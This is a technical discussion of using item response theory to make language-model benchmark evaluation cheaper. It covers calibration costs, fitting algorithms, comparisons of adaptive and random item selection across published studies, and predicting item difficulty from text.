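Batching means the tester chooses every item in a batch before seeing the answers to the others. This loses the most information at the start, when the ability estimate is poor. If a model has an ability of 2 and the first ten Rasch items all have difficulty 0, they provide about 1.05 units of information, compared with 2.5 from ten perfectly matched items, a difference of about six matched items. A test that adapts after every answer also starts with poorly matched items, so batching itself loses less, perhaps three items. Later batches lose very little because the estimate moves less. If the test stops at a precision target,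 batches of ten can also run up to nine items past it.

The software should also avoid filling a batch with near-duplicates. Ten items that are highly informative at the same ability level may cover the same topic or share a text. Content limits, which an item-by-item test can apply between choices, have to apply to the batch as a whole.

Multistage tests take this further by preparing the groups in advance. Every model takes the same first group, and its score determines whether the second group is easy, medium or hard. A multistage test has at least two stages, and one with many small groups comes close to a fully adaptive test. Experts can check each group for balance and errors before any model takes it, and the testing software needs only a table matching scores to groups. But a strong model that does badly on the first group by chance may get a second group that is too easy, and a two-stage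 test cannot correct this.

Another option is to choose a new item whenever a machine becomes free, using the answers available so far. With ten machines, each choice is missing at most nine results, and no machine waits for the slowest task in a batch. But failures may take longer than successes, in which case the early answers would come mostly from tasks the model solved, and the estimate would be too high until the slower tasks finish.

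### When does calibration pay for itself?

Calibrating N items on M models takes MN answers. Each later test of n items saves N − n answers compared with running the full benchmark. If all answers cost the same, the number of new models needed to recover the outlay is

T = MN / (N − n)

The number of new models needed to break even is slightly more than M when n is small compared with N. With M = 102 calibration models, N = 14,000 questions and n = 100 questions per short test, calibration takes 1,428,000 answers and each test saves 13,900, so the tester breaks even at the 103rd new model. Shortening the test to n = 10 still puts the break-even point at the 103rd model, because calibration accounts for almost all of the answers.

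With a small benchmark, it takes more new models before shorter tests save as many responses as calibration used, because each test skips fewer items. With 500 items, 102 calibration models and 100-item tests, it takes 128 new models. For the 77 long tasks, calibrating on 15 models and giving each new model 30 tasks would reach that point after 25 new models, but 15 models are far too few to estimate discriminations well. Enlarging the calibration set would be expensive, because the 1,145 scored attempts in that study cost an average of $48 each, or about $55,000 in total.

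Answers do not all cost the same, and that can change the result a great deal. If an answer from a calibration model costs k and an answer from a new model costs q, the formula becomes

T = kMN / (q(N − n))

In *CFAgentBench*, the same number of tokens costs about 19 times as much at Claude Opus 4.8's list price as on the most expensive open-weight model. At that ratio, the break-even point in the 14,000-item example falls from 103 new models to six. But cheap models tend to be weaker and may fail all the hard items, which would leave the difficulty of those items unknown.

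The formula also treats calibration entirely as an added expense, which is often too pessimistic. Calibration gives each calibration model a score on the full benchmark. If the tester wanted those scores anyway, the only added expense is fitting the item response model.

Public answers have the same effect. Li and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both calibrated on answers that the Open LLM Leaderboard had already collected, so they needed no new ones. Truong and colleagues also published the fitted difficulties for 22 HELM datasets, and anyone who uses them saves money from the first new model onwards. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied how scores grow with training, using 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions. A complete matrix of that size has about 249 million answers, so reuse matters even more. The study calibrated on existing answers and then needed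 only 50 questions per benchmark.

Private benchmarks have no public model responses, and old public responses become less useful as models improve. If a tester has to add R new models to the calibration set every year, the same formula applies with R in place of M. Calibrating a large item bank on 20 new models a year saves computation overall only if the tester gives short tests to at least 21 other models that year. A public leaderboard could easily reach that number, but a company that tests three or four models a year would do better to run the full benchmark, unless it can use someone else's calibration.

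### How software fits the parameters

Fitting is difficult because neither the abilities nor the item parameters are known in advance. A 2PL fit on 102 models and 14,000 items has 28,102 unknowns. The most direct approach alternates between the two sets, as Frick, Krivošija and Munteanu (2024), in *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models*, describe:

```
guess all abilities and item parameters
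repeat
    hold the items fixed and fit each subject's ability
    hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's parameters
until the estimates stop changing, or the time runs out
```

In the 2PL, each of these steps consists of small logistic regressions, a standard problem with a single best solution. When the abilities are fixed, each item's regression predicts its right and wrong answers from the subjects' abilities. These regressions are independent, so a computer can fit them in parallel. The time for each pass is proportional to the number of answers. The 3PL is harder to fit because the guessing parameter can create several local solutions.

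This method, joint maximum likelihood, is biased when the test is short because it treats rough ability estimates as exact. In the Rasch model, it spreads the difficulty estimates too widely by a factor of about N/(N − 1), where N is the number of items. The excess is 11 per cent with ten items but 0.1 per cent with 1,000. Psychometricians therefore had good reason to avoid the method for school tests, but the bias is negligible for most language model benchmarks.

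Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the bias by not estimating individual abilities during the fit. It assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and averages over them on a grid, usually with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. The software first calculates how probable each grid point is for each subject, given that subject's answers. It then refits every item, treating each subject as spread over the grid according to those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the item parameters barely change. With a grid of 41 points, each round takes about 41 times as much work as one pass through the answers. With three abilities, the same spacing needs 41³ = 68,921 points, so software for several abilities usually samples points instead.

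Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces thousands of plausible sets of parameters instead of one best set. It moves between sets by random steps, visiting them in proportion to their posterior probability. The spread of the visited sets shows how uncertain each parameter is, including the uncertainty that a standard adaptive test ignores. But MCMC needs thousands of passes through the data and must run its steps in order, so it suits a calibration that can run overnight.

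Variational methods approximate the full posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each parameter, and adjust the centres and widths to match the posterior as closely as possible. They can work on small random portions of the data at a time, so they should scale to very large matrices. The simpler shape often makes the parameters look more certain than they are.

### Splitting or sampling the data

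Li and colleagues reduced the work of calibration by splitting each bank into between 6 and 50 parts of at least 100 items and fitting each part separately. Each part then has its own zero and unit of ability, so the parts need a common scale. Because every model answered every item, the abilities of the same models provide the link. If abilities in one part have mean m and standard deviation s, and in the reference part M and S, the conversion is

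θ′ = Aθ + B,  with A = S/s and B = M − Am

Here M is a mean, not the number of models. Each difficulty b becomes Ab + B, each discrimination a becomes a/A, and the guessing parameters stay the same. This leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged.

Li and colleagues say that the split reduces computation, which grows with the cube of the number of items. For HellaSwag, fitting 50 parts of 112 items would take 2,500 times less computation than a single fit of 5,600. This holds for software that handles one large matrix covering all the items at once. The alternating method and EM with one ability take time roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so splitting mainly lets them run the parts in parallel. Splitting also makes the estimates less precise, because each part estimates abilities from far fewer items.

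Frick and colleagues instead reduce the data to a coreset, a small weighted sample that can stand in for the whole. The software then needs only the sampled subjects and their weights to fit an item. For every possible setting of the item's parameters, the misfit measured on the sample must stay within a chosen margin, say 10 per cent, of its value on the full data. The method samples subjects in proportion to an upper limit on how much each could contribute to the total misfit, because plain random sampling may miss the few unusual subjects who strongly affect the fit, such as able ones who failed an easy item. Some datasets have no small coreset, however.

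Coresets make sense for the international school survey PISA, which tests about 600,000 students, but they seem unnecessary for most language model calibrations. The HellaSwag matrix of 3,467 models and 5,600 items has 19 million entries and fits in about 20 megabytes. A coreset also saves only fitting time, since the models have already answered the items.

### How fast are the fits?

Qu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of running times. Their own method for the 2PL replaces the misfit function with a quadratic that touches it at the current estimate and lies above it everywhere else. Minimising the quadratic is an ordinary least-squares problem and never increases the true misfit. The method then constructs a new quadratic at the new estimate and repeats. Each round takes time proportional to the number of observed answers, so missing answers make it faster.

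They timed the new method on their six leaderboard benchmarks, which have between 541 and 12,032 items, repeating each fit 50 times on a single processor core. It was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative that finished. The largest benchmark has 22 times as many items as the smallest, and the new method took 104 times as long on it, compared with 392 and 508 times as long for two general-purpose optimisers. Even the new method therefore took more time per answer on the largest benchmark than on the smallest.

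The comparison covers mirt, which uses EM, only on the two benchmarks where it produced estimates. In simulations, the variational package py-irt was slower and clearly less accurate than the others, so Qu and colleagues left it out of the comparison on real data. They ran it mostly with default settings, so the result is stronger evidence about that package than about variational methods in general.

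These differences in speed matter if you refit a bank every week or try many versions of a model, but they are small next to the computation needed to generate the data. The largest of the six matrices has 26.6 million answers. A thousand passes through it, the most that Qu and colleagues allowed, take roughly as much arithmetic as a 7-billion-parameter model needs for 19 tokens. Convergence and accurate estimates therefore matter more than speed when choosing software.

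## How much testing does adaptive selection save?

Published savings from adaptive testing usually lie between 80 and 99.9 per cent. These figures compare a short adaptive test with the whole benchmark, but any short test saves most of the cost. A random sample of 100 items from a benchmark of 5,600 saves 98 per cent. A fairer comparison is with a random sample that gives an equally accurate result. In the experiments below, that sample often needs 1.5 to 3.5 times as many items as the adaptive test, though it sometimes needs fewer and occasionally far more.

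Adaptive tests also score answers differently from ordinary random tests. They estimate an ability, while a random test usually reports the share of right answers. A tester can get the benefit of IRT scoring without choosing items adaptively, so the effect of scoring needs to be separated from the effect of adaptive selection.

### Better scoring or better items?

Hofmann and colleagues separated the effect of scoring by ability from the effect of choosing items adaptively. They tested six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 training checkpoints per model, for a total of 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. They compared random items scored by accuracy, random items scored by 2PL ability, and adaptively chosen items also scored by 2PL ability.

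The main check was how well a short test predicted a model's rank on a different benchmark, because a useful test should predict more than results on its own items. The benchmark pairs were ARC with MMLU, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. A short test on one benchmark predicted each checkpoint's rank by accuracy on the other. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual ranks, so lower is better.

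| Items | Random, scored by accuracy | Random, scored by ability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 10 items, the full method nearly halves the rank distance, from 20.0 to 10.1. Better scoring accounts for 5.9 of the 9.9 places gained, and better items for the other 4.0. With 100 items, scoring accounts for 6.3 of the 8.2 places gained. With 500 items, the total gain is only 0.8 places, almost all of it from scoring. A tester who has calibrated items can therefore get most of this improvement even if they draw the items at random and run them all in parallel.

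Adaptive selection still saves many items on this measure. Ten adaptive items did slightly better than 100 random ones scored the same way. But this ratio is so large partly because extra items hardly help at that point. Even accuracy on the full benchmark has a rank distance of 9.1, the same as with 500 random items. The two benchmarks in each pair measure somewhat different things, and a longer test can't remove that difference. Chance also affects the figures, since 100 random items scored by accuracy did worse than 50.

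The source of the gain varied between models. On tests of 100 items, scoring K2-65B, the largest model, by ability instead of accuracy made no real difference to its rank distance (5.2 versus 5.1), while adaptive selection reduced it to 2.1. For Pythia-2.8B, the smallest, ability scoring reduced the distance from 23.1 to 8.3, and adaptive selection reduced it only slightly further, to 8.1. Small models may guess on many questions, which would make their accuracy depend heavily on luck.

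People who watch a training run also want a smooth curve, so that they can tell progress from noise. Hofmann and colleagues measured roughness by adding up all the changes between successive checkpoints, up or down, and dividing by the net change over the whole run. A curve that only rises has a ratio of about 1. With 100 items, the ratio was 19.8 for random items scored by accuracy, 17.8 for random items scored by estimated ability, and 6.1 for the adaptive test. With 500 items, the ratios were 10.2, 10.9 and 4.9. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing better items, and with 500 items, scoring random items by ability instead of accuracy made the curves slightly rougher.

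This measure probably exaggerates the advantage. Full-benchmark accuracy scored 23.8, more than twice the value for 500 random items, even though a score based on every item should fluctuate less. The likely reason is that the measure divides by net change, so the result is huge whenever a model's accuracy ends close to where it began, however small the fluctuations are. With 100 random items scored by accuracy, MMLU had a value of 49.7 and HellaSwag only 3.8, so MMLU alone contributed about 40 per cent of the average. The adaptive test also reduced the HellaSwag figure, but only to 2.0.

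Adaptive selection can also reveal progress late in training. During the last 30 per cent of OLMo2-7B's training, the model's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level. Its estimated ability on 500 adaptively selected items kept rising, because the selection had shifted to questions the model was still learning to answer.

### How many random items would do as well?

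Li and colleagues tested finished models instead of checkpoints. For each of five benchmarks, they gave their adaptive test, ATLAS, to 386 to 521 models not used for calibration. The tests averaged 30 to 89 items, depending on the benchmark and the precision target.

Their reference value is the same model's result on the whole item bank. This shows how well a short test reproduces a long one, but not whether either measures what it is meant to measure. Filtering had already removed the bank's easiest and least discriminating items, including 189 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Some agreement between the ability estimates is built in, because the most discriminating items have the most influence on the whole-bank estimate and are also the ones an adaptive test tends to select.

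To estimate accuracy from a short test, Li and colleagues first estimate ability and then use it to predict the chance of success on every item the model did not answer. The estimate is

estimated accuracy = (right answers seen + sum of predicted chances on the other items) / N

where N is the number of items in the bank. Their description implies that they scored the 100-item random baseline in this way too. If so, comparing it with ATLAS isolates the effect of choosing items, because both tests use the same scoring.

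On HellaSwag, 41 adaptive items gave an average error of 0.020 in accuracy, and 100 random items gave 0.024. If the error of a random test shrinks with the square root of its length, the number of random items needed to match the adaptive test is

100 × (error with 100 random items / error of the adaptive test)²

For HellaSwag, this is 144 items, 3.5 times as many as the adaptive test used. The table gives the same rough calculation for every benchmark at the strictest precision target.

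| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Error, adaptive | Error, 100 random items | Random items to match | Ratio to adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 144 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 83 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 104 | 1.5 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 82 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 44 | 0.6 |

Adaptive selection therefore needs fewer items than random selection on three of the five benchmarks. On the other two, ARC and GSM8K, a random test would apparently match the adaptive one with fewer items. But all five adaptive tests use 89 to 99 per cent fewer items than the whole bank, which is why Li and colleagues can report a reduction of about 90 per cent.

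The calculation is rough because the adaptive errors don't follow the square-root rule. On ARC, moving from the loosest precision target to the strict one lengthened the test from 30 items to 89 but reduced the error only from 0.034 to 0.032, whereas the rule predicts 0.020. Much of the remaining error must come from the item response model's predictions rather than from too few answers. With the loosest target, the tests had 30 to 32 items, and the same calculation gives ratios from 1.2 on GSM8K to 4.4 on HellaSwag.

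IRT scoring can be less accurate than a plain count of right answers. On WinoGrande, a count over 70 random items should give an average error of at most about 0.046, slightly lower than the adaptive test's 0.048. The 2PL version of ATLAS did better there, with an error of 0.036 from 51 items. IRT scoring helps on HellaSwag, where a plain count for a model that gets 80 per cent right would need about 240 random items to match the 41 adaptive ones.

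The savings look larger for a tester who needs only an ability estimate than for one who needs the official benchmark score. On ARC, the adaptive test's average error in ability was 0.084, compared with 0.183 for 100 random items. The square-root rule then gives a ratio of 5.3 instead of 0.9. The ratio is 5.7 on HellaSwag, 5.4 on TruthfulQA, 1.7 on WinoGrande and 1.4 on GSM8K. The saving is smaller for the benchmark score because it gives every item the same weight, including the many uninformative items that an adaptive test skips and whose results it has to predict.

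Li and colleagues also tested how consistent the rankings were, again without adaptive selection. They split each benchmark into two random halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 when they ranked by accuracy and 0.981 when they ranked by ability. The smallest improvement was on HellaSwag, from 0.994 to 0.996.

The Spearman-Brown formula from classical test theory can express these improvements as equivalent increases in test length. If r is the correlation between two versions of a test, r / (1 − r) is proportional to the test's length. By this rule, switching from accuracy to ability stabilizes the ranking as much as making the test 1.4 times as long on ARC and 3.1 times as long on WinoGrande.

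Models also rank differently by ability than by accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Between 23 and 31 per cent of models moved more than ten places, but the lists had more than 3,000 models, so ten places is about 0.3 per cent of a list.

### A medical exam calibrated on students

Calibrating a question bank on tens of thousands of people avoids most of the noise in item parameters, which makes the effect of adaptive selection easier to measure. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* used such a bank, from a Chinese medical examination. It tested 38 models on all 2,815 questions and then gave each a separate adaptive test, which stopped at a standard error of 0.3. The adaptive tests averaged 37 questions, or 1.3 per cent of the bank. Average token use fell from 1.77 million to about 30,000, and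 average time from 6.9 hours to 8.4 minutes.

Stronger models needed longer tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 23 questions and OpenAI's o1 needed 73. o1's estimated ability on the full question bank was 2.25, but the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, so the software had no well-matched questions to give it.

The study also compared adaptive and random selection on 3,600 simulated test takers with known abilities. To reach a standard error of 0.316, the adaptive test needed 58 questions on average and the random test needed 89, about 1.5 times as many. When both tests were fixed at 50 questions, the typical error was 0.398 for the adaptive test and 0.506 for the random one. By the square-root rule, the random test would need about 81 questions to match the adaptive test's error.

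The results on real models are harder to trust. The paper reports a correlation of 0.988 between adaptive and full-bank abilities and an identical ranking of all 38 models. But some of these models are less than 0.02 apart on the full bank, and tests with a standard error of 0.3 should put many of them in the wrong order. In the published table, two models each answered 24 questions, and one got 62.5 per cent right and the other 37.5 per cent, yet their abilities are −0.24 and −0.34. Such close abilities are difficult to explain when most questions in the bank have nearly the same difficulty, so the table may match some abilities to the wrong models. Such an error would not affect the average test length or the simulation.

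### Why do two safety studies report different savings?

Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the shortest adaptive test that ranks models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. They held out ten models at a time, calibrated on the rest, and required a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full safety score. The last column of the table shows how well the same number of random items ranked the models when each model was scored by its share of safe answers.

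| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Saving against the full benchmark | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.78 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | Target not reached | 0.97 at 3,000 items |

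The percentage saved depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. A 20-item test saves 80 per cent of the items on SimpleSafetyTests and would save 99.6 per cent on AIR-Bench. Comparing adaptive selection with random selection is more informative. Adaptive selection clearly helped on AIR-Bench, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests, helped a little on WMDP, and did not help on HarmBench.

On SafetyBench, a collection of multiple-choice safety questions, adaptive selection increased the number of questions needed. Random items reached the target with about 556 questions, while 3,000 adaptive ones gave a correlation of only 0.82. The cause must be the choice of items rather than the scoring, because 3,000 random items scored by ability also reached 0.97. Spagliardi and colleagues had answers from only 29 models on this benchmark, which left 19 for calibration after they held out ten. With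 so few models, many items probably seemed good at separating strong models from weak ones only by chance. The estimates were still useful for short tests. Methods that used them did much better than random selection at 19 items (about 0.71 against 0.46), but the advantage disappeared as the test grew.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead judged tests by the error in a model's predicted score on the full benchmark. They calibrated on three quarters of their models, tested the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. For both the random and the adaptive tests, they used the calibration models to learn how a short-test result translates into a full score.

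About ten adaptive items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random items. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard measures whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. By the square-root rule, the ten adaptive items were as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the saving at 97 to 99 per cent of the full cost, but ten random items would save just as much.

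The advantage fell to between 4 and 21 per cent with 25 items. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection did better on a combined score for all eight, where 25 adaptive items gave 22 per cent less error than 25 random ones. Random selection needed about 55 items to match that. The square-root rule predicts only 41, so it can understate the saving as well as overstate it.

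The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench: Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one. Their different criteria could explain this. Ten models are often far enough apart that even rough scores put them in nearly the right order, so more accurate scores may not improve the ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also had about twice as many calibration models on HarmBench and used priors that make overestimated discriminations less likely. Both studies found that adaptive selection helps most on very short tests.

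### Stopping when the order is clear

A tester who only wants to know which model is better doesn't need the same precision for every model. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* introduces a test that runs several models together and stops when it can separate each model from its neighbours in the ranking. If models A and B have estimated abilities θ_A and θ_B, the chance that A is better is approximately

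Φ((θ_A − θ_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the standardised gap into a probability. At the 95 per cent confidence level, two models with standard errors of 0.3 must be about 0.83 apart. If a pair is still undecided, the software gives the next item to whichever model offers the larger expected reduction in uncertainty per dollar, which is often the cheaper one.

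The experiment used 21 models and five text-generation datasets, with nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each round, the researchers calibrated on 17 models, each at four temperature settings, and ranked the remaining four. Their budget was equivalent to 20 items per model, and the tests used about 2 per cent of the available items.

The adaptive method averaged a Kendall's tau of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random sampling at the same cost. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Four models make six pairs, so the adaptive method ranked an average of about 0.75 pairs wrongly per round, compared with 1.14 for random sampling.

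The method also reports its uncertainty. With about 2 per cent of the testing used in the full evaluation, it ranked one model above the other in roughly half the pairs, and these rankings were right 99 per cent of the time. It declared the other 51 per cent of pairs tied, while the full evaluation found ties in only 26 per cent.

Stopping early saved 32 per cent of items and 39 per cent of cost, compared with giving all four models as many items as the most heavily tested one received. The longer tests had a slightly higher tau of 0.78. These savings exclude the cost of calibration, which took 68 full runs (17 models at four temperatures). The paper estimates that the savings cover that cost after roughly 70 new evaluations, which is consistent with the break-even formula in the previous section.

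### Counting tokens instead of items

The methods above treat every item as equally expensive for a given model. That is reasonable for a set of similar multiple-choice questions but not for a mixture of benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o used 60 times as many tokens on an average "buggy tables" problem as on an MMLU question about world religions.

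One study collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, in areas such as mathematics, programming and finance, to predict a new model's accuracy on tasks it had not attempted. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers fitted an item response model with several abilities to the answers of 55 language models and tested the other ten. One of these abilities affects every item, so an answer on one task can help predict accuracy on all the others.

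Their selection rule picks the item that would most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions on the target tasks, rather than the item most informative about any single ability, because precision about a rarely needed ability helps little with those predictions. The average error on 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128, so using eight times as many items improved the predictions by only about one point.

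To account for token use, Krumdick and colleagues divide each item's expected information by the average number of tokens that the training models used on it, counting both the question and the answer. Suppose that one item provides 0.25 units of information for 300 tokens and another provides 1 unit for 6,000. The longer item would be selected under the usual rule, but the shorter one would be selected under the token-aware rule because it provides five times as much information per token. Reaching 10 units takes 40 short items and 12,000 tokens, or 10 long items and 60,000 tokens.

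This adjustment cut the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 percentage points from 141,000 to 22,000, or by about 85 per cent. This reduction is in addition to the one from adaptive selection, and it can be large even if the test contains more items.

This method depends on having cheap items that help predict performance on expensive ones. If all the items in a benchmark cost about the same, dividing by cost doesn't change which ones are selected. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, whose answers can vary enormously in length. A preliminary analysis suggested that the results extend to them, but the average cost for other models may be a poor guide to how many tokens a new reasoning model will use. A tester could update the expected costs during the test as the model's actual token use becomes clear.

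### What makes the saving large or small

If the item response model is right and both tests use IRT scoring, the number of random items that one adaptive item replaces is

average information of the chosen items / average information of all items

Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, all with difficulty equal to the model's ability. A hundred of them have a discrimination of 2 and the rest have 0.5. Each high-discrimination item provides 1 unit of information and each of the others provides 0.0625, so a random item provides 0.156 on average. An adaptive test of up to 100 items can consist entirely of high-discrimination items, each of which replaces 6.4 random ones. A longer test also has to use low-discrimination items, so the ratio falls to 3.4 for 200 adaptive items, which provide as much information as 680 random ones, and to 1.6 for 500.

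This is one reason the advantage shrinks in longer tests. Spagliardi and colleagues give the same explanation for AIR-Bench, where random selection caught up at around 50 items. The other reason is that some errors, such as those from poor calibration or a model that fits badly, don't shrink with more items. Once those errors dominate, choosing better items makes little difference.

The saving therefore depends strongly on how much precision the tester wants. In the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, which has 198 usable questions, Li and colleagues needed 100 questions for a target standard error of 0.1 but only 10 for a target of 0.3. As with the chemistry questions described earlier, the shorter test was much less accurate.

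Adaptive selection can reduce the number of questions needed even when discrimination varies little between questions. In the medical bank, discriminations vary by only 8 per cent around their mean, but the adaptive test still needed about a third fewer questions than random selection. A test of 58 questions can use the most discriminating 2 per cent of the bank. If the discriminations follow a bell curve, those questions provide about 1.4 times the average information, which is close to the 1.5 times found in the simulation.

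Spagliardi and colleagues propose using the spread of item discriminations relative to their mean to predict whether adaptive selection will help. The prediction failed in both directions in their own data. SimpleSafetyTests had the narrowest spread but a clear benefit, while SafetyBench had one of the two widest spreads and the worst result. Calibration error also makes discriminations look more varied, and the two benchmarks with the widest spreads, WMDP and SafetyBench, were the two with only 29 models.

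A dataset's average discrimination doesn't reliably predict whether adaptive selection will help either. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, random sampling did slightly better than adaptive selection on the dataset with the lowest average discrimination, a test of finding personal information in text (tau of 0.72 for random sampling, 0.67 for adaptive selection). But adaptive selection also gained nothing on the dataset with the highest, a set of government reports to summarise (0.82 for random sampling, 0.81 for adaptive selection).

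A direct trial is more reliable than either number. A tester who already has a response matrix can hold out some of its models, replay their stored answers as adaptive and random tests of the same length, and compare the errors. This requires no new model answers. The trial should use IRT scoring for both kinds of test and also include a plain count of right answers, because IRT scoring sometimes makes the estimate worse.

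## Can the parameters be had without testing many models on every question?

Calibration usually requires every calibration model to answer every item, so with 102 models, adding 1,000 new items to a bank takes 102,000 new answers. Trying out new school exam questions can also take months and several thousand examinees, according to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025). Researchers have tried to reduce this testing by using the text of the items, the probabilities behind each answer, the overlap between old and new data, and cheaper test-takers.

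### Predicting difficulty from the text

Truong and colleagues collect one response matrix, use it to train a predictor of difficulty, and then apply the predictor to new items that no model has answered. They call this amortised calibration. The predictor starts from an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that the language model Llama-3-8B computes from the question and a short description of its dataset. A linear formula turns the embedding e into a difficulty:

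b̂ = w·e + w₀

There are two ways to find the weights w, as Truong and colleagues explain. The plug-in method first calibrates the old items as usual and then picks the weights that minimise the squared gaps between b̂ and the calibrated difficulties. The joint method never estimates separate difficulties. It picks the weights and abilities that maximise

Σ log P(u | θ, b̂)

where the sum runs over all the recorded answers. One predictor for all 22 datasets has 4,097 weights, which take the place of 217,268 separate difficulties in the main experiment.

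The researchers judged the fit by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary Rasch calibration had an average AUC of 0.83 on answers not used in the fit, and amortised calibration came close to the ordinary method on all 22 datasets.

A high AUC is weaker evidence of accurate difficulty estimates than it seems, because knowing which models are strong also raises it. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows this on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. Difficulties fitted to real answers gave an AUC of 0.937. Giving every task the same difficulty still gave 0.715, and using the average difficulty of each task's benchmark gave 0.806, although neither method separates hard tasks from easy ones within a benchmark.

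Comparing a predictor with a baseline that ignores the tasks is therefore more informative. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for four coding benchmarks. The table gives the AUC on tasks the predictor had not seen. The predictor in the second column of figures uses only an embedding of the task description, as Truong and colleagues' does. The predictor in the third also uses the reference solution, the tests, the state of the code and a language model's ratings of the task.

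| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Task description | Full method | Fitted to real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.755 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.726 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.776 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The full method closes 30 to 54 per cent of the gap between the baseline and real calibration. On GSO, a set of software optimisation tasks, using the description alone did worse than ignoring the tasks. When Ge and colleagues left a whole benchmark out of training, the AUC on it was 0.67 to 0.74, compared with 0.91 for real calibration.

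Krsteski and Meyer also measured how well predicted difficulties rank the tasks within a benchmark. The rank correlation with the fitted difficulties was 0.399 when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when it had not. Text length alone gave a correlation of about 0.1.

### What a wrong difficulty costs

Suppose the difficulties in a bank have a standard deviation of 1, and the subject has average ability. If the tester knows every difficulty exactly, a Rasch test of items matched to the subject's ability needs about 32 per cent fewer items than a random test scored by the number right. If the tester has predictions that correlate 0.4 with the true difficulties, the typical error in a predicted difficulty is 0.92, and the reduction falls to about 5 per cent. The reduction is larger for very strong and very weak subjects.

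A longer test averages out independent errors but not shared ones. If the predictor rates every item on a new topic 0.5 too hard, a test on that topic will overestimate every model's ability by 0.5. This could easily happen if the topic was missing from the predictor's training data.

A faulty item is also hard to detect from its text. Krsteski and Meyer discuss a SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI had flagged in an audit because its description left out necessary information. Its predicted difficulty was about average for the benchmark, but agents solved it only 9 per cent of the time, which put its fitted difficulty about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A tester who relies on predictions will miss such a task, which real answers would reveal.

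Amortised calibration avoids collecting answers to new items, which can take a lot of compute for agent tasks. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting the difficulty of 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for ten attempts at each task. The method still requires a first response matrix. The predictions seem good enough to discard draft tasks that are probably too easy, or to serve as a prior that a few real answers can correct, but not to set the final difficulties in a precise test.

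### Writing items to order

A predictor can also help to fill gaps in a bank, such as the lack of questions hard enough for o1 in the medical bank. Truong and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write a question when given a dataset's description and a target difficulty. It first learned to imitate the existing questions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to the distance between the target and the difficulty that the predictor assigned to the new question:

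reward = −|b̂ − target|

For each item, the generator writes 64 candidates and the software keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. The average gap between predicted and target difficulty was 0.12 for training targets and 0.15 for new ones, about a tenth of the gap without the reinforcement learning step. But if predictions are typically wrong by 0.9, a new item's real difficulty will typically miss the target by about that much. Training against a predictor may make this worse, by teaching the generator to write questions whose difficulty the predictor overestimates.

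The researchers did check some generated items on real models. They produced two sets of 1,000 prompts in the style of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench and collected answers from 35 models. For the eight models left out of calibration, abilities estimated from the original and the generated prompts correlated at 0.81. That is encouraging, but with eight models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96.

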